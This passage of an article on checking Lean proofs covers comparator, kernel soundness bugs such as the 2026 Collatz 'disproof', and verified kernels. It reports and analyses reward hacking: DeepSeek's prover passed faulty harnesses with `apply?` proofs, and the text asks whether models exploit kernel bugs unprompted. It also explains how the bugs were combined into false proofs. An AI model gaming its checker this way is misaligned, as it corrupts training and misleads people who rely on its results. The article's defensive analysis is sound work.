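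The fourth step is necessary because Lean lets an author redefine the natural numbers or their operations, then prove something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns. Detecting this requires comparing the definitions, not just the text of the two theorems.

According to its documented steps, comparator should catch both forms of the `apply?` fault, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it doesn't address the fault. If Lean never stored the theorem, the fourth step has nothing to match, and if the proof depends on `sorryAx`, it fails the fifth step.

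Comparator still depends on several conditions. The sandbox has to work, and at least one of the kernels has to be correct. The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file. Above all, the challenge has to be right. If it contains contradictory assumptions, comparator will accept a proof that exploits them.

Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof need further checks. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true:

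```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
```

`Answer` is supposed to be either `True` or `False`, but a prover can define it as `RiemannHypothesis` itself, which makes the theorem trivial. Comparator would accept this because the definition has the right type and the proof is valid. According to its documentation, a person or another program must therefore check every such answer.

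### What a wrong reward teaches

In training, a false statement mostly wastes computing time. A statement that is too easy can do more harm, because the model gets a reward for a valid proof of the wrong thing. A model may learn to look for contradictory assumptions, but this is useful only if they are common in the training problems, since it brings no reward on problems whose assumptions are consistent. They could be common if a translation program made the same mistake thousands of times, such as failing to exclude zero.

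A faulty harness is more dangerous than a wrong statement because the same trick can work on many unrelated theorems. Suppose a model attempts a hard theorem 32 times without proving it, but the harness accepts one attempt that ends with `apply?`. In GRPO, that false proof gets an advantage of +5.57, and each other attempt gets −0.18. On an easier theorem, where the harness accepts 24 of 32 attempts, the same trick gets only +0.58. Training therefore reinforces the trick most strongly on theorems that the model can't prove.

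Developers often discard theorems that a model never proves, but a single false success would keep this one in the set. In expert iteration, the false proof would also join the training data for the next round.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained with reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim. DeepSeek's small prover repeatedly used `apply?` this way, and its training may well have taught it to, but Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from the two other provers. Researchers could test whether a faulty harness teaches a prover to exploit it by training two copies of the same prover, one with the faulty harness and the other with a repaired version, as Helff and colleagues did with their logic puzzles.

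Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a repaired version of Lean, checking each proof's axioms, and applying the strictest available checks to the training reward itself. An evaluation is much easier to correct than a trained model. Vamshi and Yang fixed their results by removing the false proofs and recounting. If a model has trained on such proofs, its developers may have to return to an earlier version and repeat the training.

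## Bugs in the Lean kernel and the verified kernels of 2026

Buzzard's fourth question is whether a proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Such a bug can be more serious than a wrong statement, which affects only one theorem. If the kernel lets through a proof of falsity, every theorem is in doubt, because anything follows from a contradiction.

Carneiro writes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4's developers added features to the kernel, such as fast arithmetic on large numbers, and these introduced a few soundness bugs. Carneiro names testing, a second implementation and formal verification as defenses. Testing helps least, because soundness bugs tend to be in places where the developers never thought an error was possible.

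In 2026 AI models became very good at searching such places. Early in the year, people using Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. In March, de Moura argued for checking Lean proofs with several independent kernels. Two programs by different authors in different languages are unlikely to contain the same mistake, so a bad proof that gets past one should fail in the other. The main independent kernel for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Carneiro's lean4lean offers less protection because it derives directly from the official C++ kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the two probably share some bugs.

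A second checker has bugs of its own. In January 2026 the Lean developer Joachim Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs many checkers on the same tests. On the first day, the checker nanoda accepted one invalid test input, a "theorem" whose statement wasn't a proposition (Breitner and Hanson, *Lean Kernel Arena*, 2026).

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only with code that ran in the same process as the kernel. According to the release note, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), such code already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool for checking untrusted submissions.

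Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found a starting number that doesn't reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

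On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of falsity and reported it. Someone could therefore have used the same bug to "prove" the conjecture just as easily. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to nested inductive types. Here is a harmless example of one:

```
inductive Tree where
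  | node (children : List Tree) : Tree
```

A tree is a node with a list of smaller trees. The definition is nested because `Tree` appears inside another type, `List`. To handle it, the kernel replaces `List Tree` with an auxiliary type, which leaves two ordinary types that refer to each other:

```
Tree       node (children : TreeList)
TreeList   nil,  cons (head : Tree) (tail : TreeList)
```

The mistake involved types with a phantom parameter, which is one that doesn't appear in the contents of the type's values. An example is a list type with a label that plays no part in what the list contains. The kernel dropped the label when it built the auxiliary type, so it never checked whether the label was well typed. Someone could put a badly typed expression there and make the kernel accept a proof of falsity. Ordinary Lean code couldn't do this, because the elaborator checks the label first.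 The exploit therefore needed a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel.

nanoda did check the label. But the older version had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, the expressions such as `p.1` that take a part out of a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and a fix had appeared a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof combined the two errors. The official kernel ignored whatever stood in the label's place, so the proof could put an expression there that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

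The usual argument for independent checkers is weaker against deliberate attacks. If two checkers each miss one bad proof in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. That calculation works for honest mistakes, but someone who builds a bad proof on purpose can find one bug in each checker and combine them. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the kernel bug worked even against comparator, and tells anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

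It isn't clear why the two bugs were found at about the same time. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner's explanation is that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

Some people suggested restricting which programs can send definitions to the kernel to prevent the attack. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can tamper with Lean's compiled files or memory without using those programs. The kernel itself has to reject bad definitions, wherever they come from. A training harness could still add the restriction as an extra precaution.

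### More bugs in August

By August 1, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel. The developers fixed all of them. As with the Collatz bug, exploiting them required special programs, but this time nanoda caught every one. The public website for comparator now runs nanoda by default. On August 24, de Moura published a second postmortem, about a hunt for soundness bugs in the kernel.

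The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of error. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a library function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme input, the function's definition gives the empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original. The company used `native_decide`, which trusts compiled code, to derive a contradiction from this disagreement and "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

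The kernel had worked correctly, and `#print axioms` listed the extra axiom that `native_decide` always adds. A harness that permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. The example matters more for compiled Lean programs, which include some of the new kernels.

### Are stored proofs dead weight?

Paulson responded to the Collatz episode on July 30, before de Moura explained why nanoda missed the error. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

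De Moura's record contradicts this. He had reported in March that nanoda rejected a bad proof from 2022, and the bugs in the August 1 list add several more examples. The August examples are somewhat weaker than they sound, because Selsam was looking for bugs in the official kernel. They show that nanoda would have stopped a bad proof based on those bugs, but not that anyone ever ran nanoda on a proof they believed and learned that it was wrong.

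For a training reward, the first kind of protection is enough. The developers want a bad proof to fail even if no model has submitted one yet. The Collatz proof fails this test only with an outdated nanoda.

Stored proofs also help with code that nobody has reviewed, because a second kernel can check the exported terms without running any of the author's programs. De Moura counts this isolation among the main benefits of proof terms. Rechecking a proof from an LCF system that keeps no such record means running the author's script again. However, a verified checker doesn't require the Curry-Howard correspondence. For people who worry most about soundness, Paulson recommends Candle, a version of HOL Light that has itself been proved correct.

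Paulson also argues that systems like Lean put too much in the kernel. Isabelle builds recursive types and functions from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles nested types directly, and the Collatz bug was in that code. He blames several of Rocq's soundness bugs on recursive functions with pattern matching in the kernel. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as he says himself, and more of them than HOL Light or HOL4.

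He isn't sure why dependent type theories don't construct these things from something simpler. Part of the reason is definitional equality. When the kernel compares two types, it has to calculate with recursive functions on trees and lists. If Lean built trees and lists from simpler types, many of the rules for these calculations would be theorems, which users would have to cite because the kernel couldn't apply them automatically.

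The construction is possible. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a tool he announced in August that can build any of Lean's inductive types from a handful of basic ones, such as equality and the natural numbers, and prove the calculation rules as theorems. Breitner thinks that people exaggerated the doubts about the theory of nested types, and that the danger lay in the complicated bookkeeping needed to implement them. That danger is still a reason to keep the bookkeeping out of the kernel, and on this point Paulson's argument is stronger.

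### Whether models exploit kernel bugs without being asked

Two of Lean's developers have given different accounts of whether AI systems try to exploit bugs in the checker. In March, de Moura said that they sometimes do during training. In December, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He considered the apparent exceptions publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky.

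Both positions could be right, because companies usually don't publish attempts made during their training runs, and Breitner can report only what he has seen. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs with `apply?` fall between the two positions. Nobody had asked for them and they relied on a fault in Lean, but the fault was outside the kernel, and there is no evidence that the model was searching for one.

The difference between the two kinds of fault probably matters. `apply?` is an ordinary tactic, so a model can find the trick by accident while trying to write a normal proof, and training can then reinforce it. The kernel bugs of July and August required kinds of programs that rarely appear in normal proofs. A model is unlikely to write one by accident, and training can't reinforce the exploit unless it does. This is less reassuring for a model that already knows a lot about software security and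 can reason about its checker before it submits anything.

### From a verifying checker to a verified one

On July 30, Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify everything it did. It was a modified nanoda with a small LCF-style proof system for set theory inside. If [e] is the set that represents an expression e, the checker had to supply a proof for each step:

```
step                       what the checker had to prove
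e simplifies to e'         [e] = [e']
e has type t               [e] ∈ [t]
```

A bug in a checker that has to prove each step can't do much harm, because a bad step has no proof. After a few weeks the checker could process a sizable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use because it had to build and keep track of an enormous number of statements about sets.

Breitner's checker also had to repeat work. When a normal checker simplifies `(fun x => b) a`, it can rely on the typing rules to guarantee that `a` is a suitable input. Breitner's checker couldn't infer this from the statement about sets alone, so it had to check the types again before each such step. He calls this extra work a "certification tax".

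A *verified* checker can run without justifying each step, because somebody has already proved that it never accepts a bad proof. One such checker is con-leche, which de Moura announced in October as the first kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision.

The theorem is that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of falsity. The model follows Carneiro's translation of Lean into sets. The theorem's proof assumes that the set theory, which in Carneiro's translation is ZFC with inaccessible cardinals, is consistent.

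This covers programming mistakes, such as the missing check behind the Collatz proof. It also covers possible flaws in Lean's logic, because it applies to whatever con-leche accepts, even if no one has written down Lean's rules correctly.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts correct proofs. Tests have to fill this gap, and the Lean Kernel Arena provides them. In late November 2026 it had 36 checkers, including some in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX, and nine of them accepted at least one invalid proof. These are the results for the kernels that come with Lean:

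| Kernel | Language | 97 invalid proofs | 150 valid proofs | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| official | C++ | all rejected | all accepted | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | all rejected | 148 accepted, 2 declined | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | all rejected | 143 accepted, 7 wrongly rejected | 40.3 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 rejected, 3 declined | 144 accepted, 6 declined | 17.0 minutes |
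| con-ron | Rust | 94 rejected, 3 declined | 144 accepted, 6 declined | 9.6 minutes |

A checker declines a test when the test uses a feature that the checker doesn't support, or when the checker crashes or runs out of time. con-leche gave no wrong verdicts, but it declined tests including the Lean development of Cedar, the language for access rules. In a training harness, a valid proof that the checker declines would score 0 unless the developers handled declined proofs separately.

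Verification has cost no speed. According to de Moura, con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Carneiro has been working for years on a more ambitious proof for lean4lean. He wants to show that the program correctly implements Lean's type theory, but the proof still needs his unproved conjecture about the types of a term. con-leche's theorem requires only a model, so it apparently doesn't need the conjecture. lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's treatment of inductive types and his proof did not yet cover them. De Moura expects that trying to verify that part would have revealed the error. The published version of Carneiro's paper reports that verification had already exposed one soundness bug. By December, Breitner had heard rumors that AI had finished the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

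### What remains to be trusted

The theorem about con-leche concerns a function as Lean defines it. The computer runs machine code that Lean's compiler produced from this definition, together with the runtime, which is supporting code for things like memory and large numbers. The Trail of Bits example shows how compiled code can differ from its definition, a problem CompCert's users also face. If such a difference affected con-leche, the running program could accept a bad proof even though the theorem is true.

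Breitner's remedy is con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that he made with AI. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The consistency theorem therefore also covers con-ron, which uses a different compiler and runtime. To pass both kernels, a bad proof would probably have to exploit an error in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching one in Rust's. The Collatz proof showed that two unrelated bugs can combine, but an attacker has fewer potential bugs to exploit here because neither program should contain mistakes in the checking algorithm.

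Lean 4.35.0 added a command that rechecks a project in a sandbox. In its strictest mode, the command runs all five kernels and a special build of the official one that stops if it detects memory corruption.

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so trusting con-leche means trusting that kernel, but only about this one proof. If someone finds another kernel bug next year, the consistency proof will still hold unless it happened to use that bug, and none of the known bugs is easy to use by accident. Con-leche can check any number of other proofs, including ones designed to exploit the official kernel.

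Other kernels can also check the proof about con-leche. One of the Arena's large tests is named after con-leche and appears to contain its Lean development, including the proof. Nanoda, lean4lean and most of the other checkers accept the test.

The proof depends on the assumption about set theory, so it gives anyone who doubts that assumption no reason to believe the conclusion. Lean does not prove its own consistency outright, which Gödel's theorem rules out if Lean is consistent. People also have to read the theorem and confirm that it expresses what they mean by consistency. This is Buzzard's first question again, but it concerns a single statement that experts can examine once.

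### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians had derived many results about prime numbers by assuming the hypothesis. According to Breitner, people rushing to check the proof turned to con-leche, which he had only just created.

A verified kernel was especially useful for the Riemann hypothesis because of the Collatz episode four months earlier. Both cases involved a famous problem and a Lean proof written with AI, and the Collatz proof had passed two kernels but turned out to be worthless. A third ordinary kernel could have had a bug too. With con-leche, the remaining doubts concern the compiler, the hardware and the set theory. The formal statement was also much less of a problem than in the classification of finite simple groups, since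 Mathlib already had a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis.

### When proofs become too large to recheck

According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of work and has about 500,000 lines of scripts. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 26 times as long. An external kernel can start checking a proof only after somebody has compiled the code and exported the terms. Just compiling the Fermat proof required the large machine that Buzzard described in his Xena Project post.

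De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. The Arena's measurements for Mathlib give a rough idea of what it would take to recheck them. The first row of the table contains measured values, and the others assume that size and time grow in proportion to the number of lines:

| Project | Lines of Lean | Exported proofs | Processor time, official kernel |
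|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | 5.9 GB | 34 minutes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 13 million | about 31 GB | about 3 hours |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | 50 million | about 120 GB | about 11 hours |
| Proposed libraries | 1 billion | about 2.4 TB | about 9 days |

AI-written code may need more or less checking per line than Mathlib, and it can be longer than necessary. Hales reports that the company Math Inc. generated about 500,000 lines for a theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and that pruning later reduced them to about 200,000.

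Libraries change daily, so a check that takes nine days of processor time has to be repeated. De Moura writes that the current approach to external kernels does not scale to projects of this size. His team is working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, which would let an external kernel process only what has changed. Until they succeed, Paulson's complaint about the size of stored proofs will become more relevant with every large project.

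Training programs have the same problem with small proofs, because they check so many. If con-leche spent 100 seconds going through all of Mathlib for each of the 8,192 proofs in one of DeepSeek's training rounds, one computer would need more than nine days. Proofs that use only part of the library would take less time, and an incremental checker could process the library once and then check only the new proofs. For now, developers can compute the reward with Lean's own kernel and send the other kernels a sample of the accepted proofs, along with any proof of a theorem the model had not proved before.
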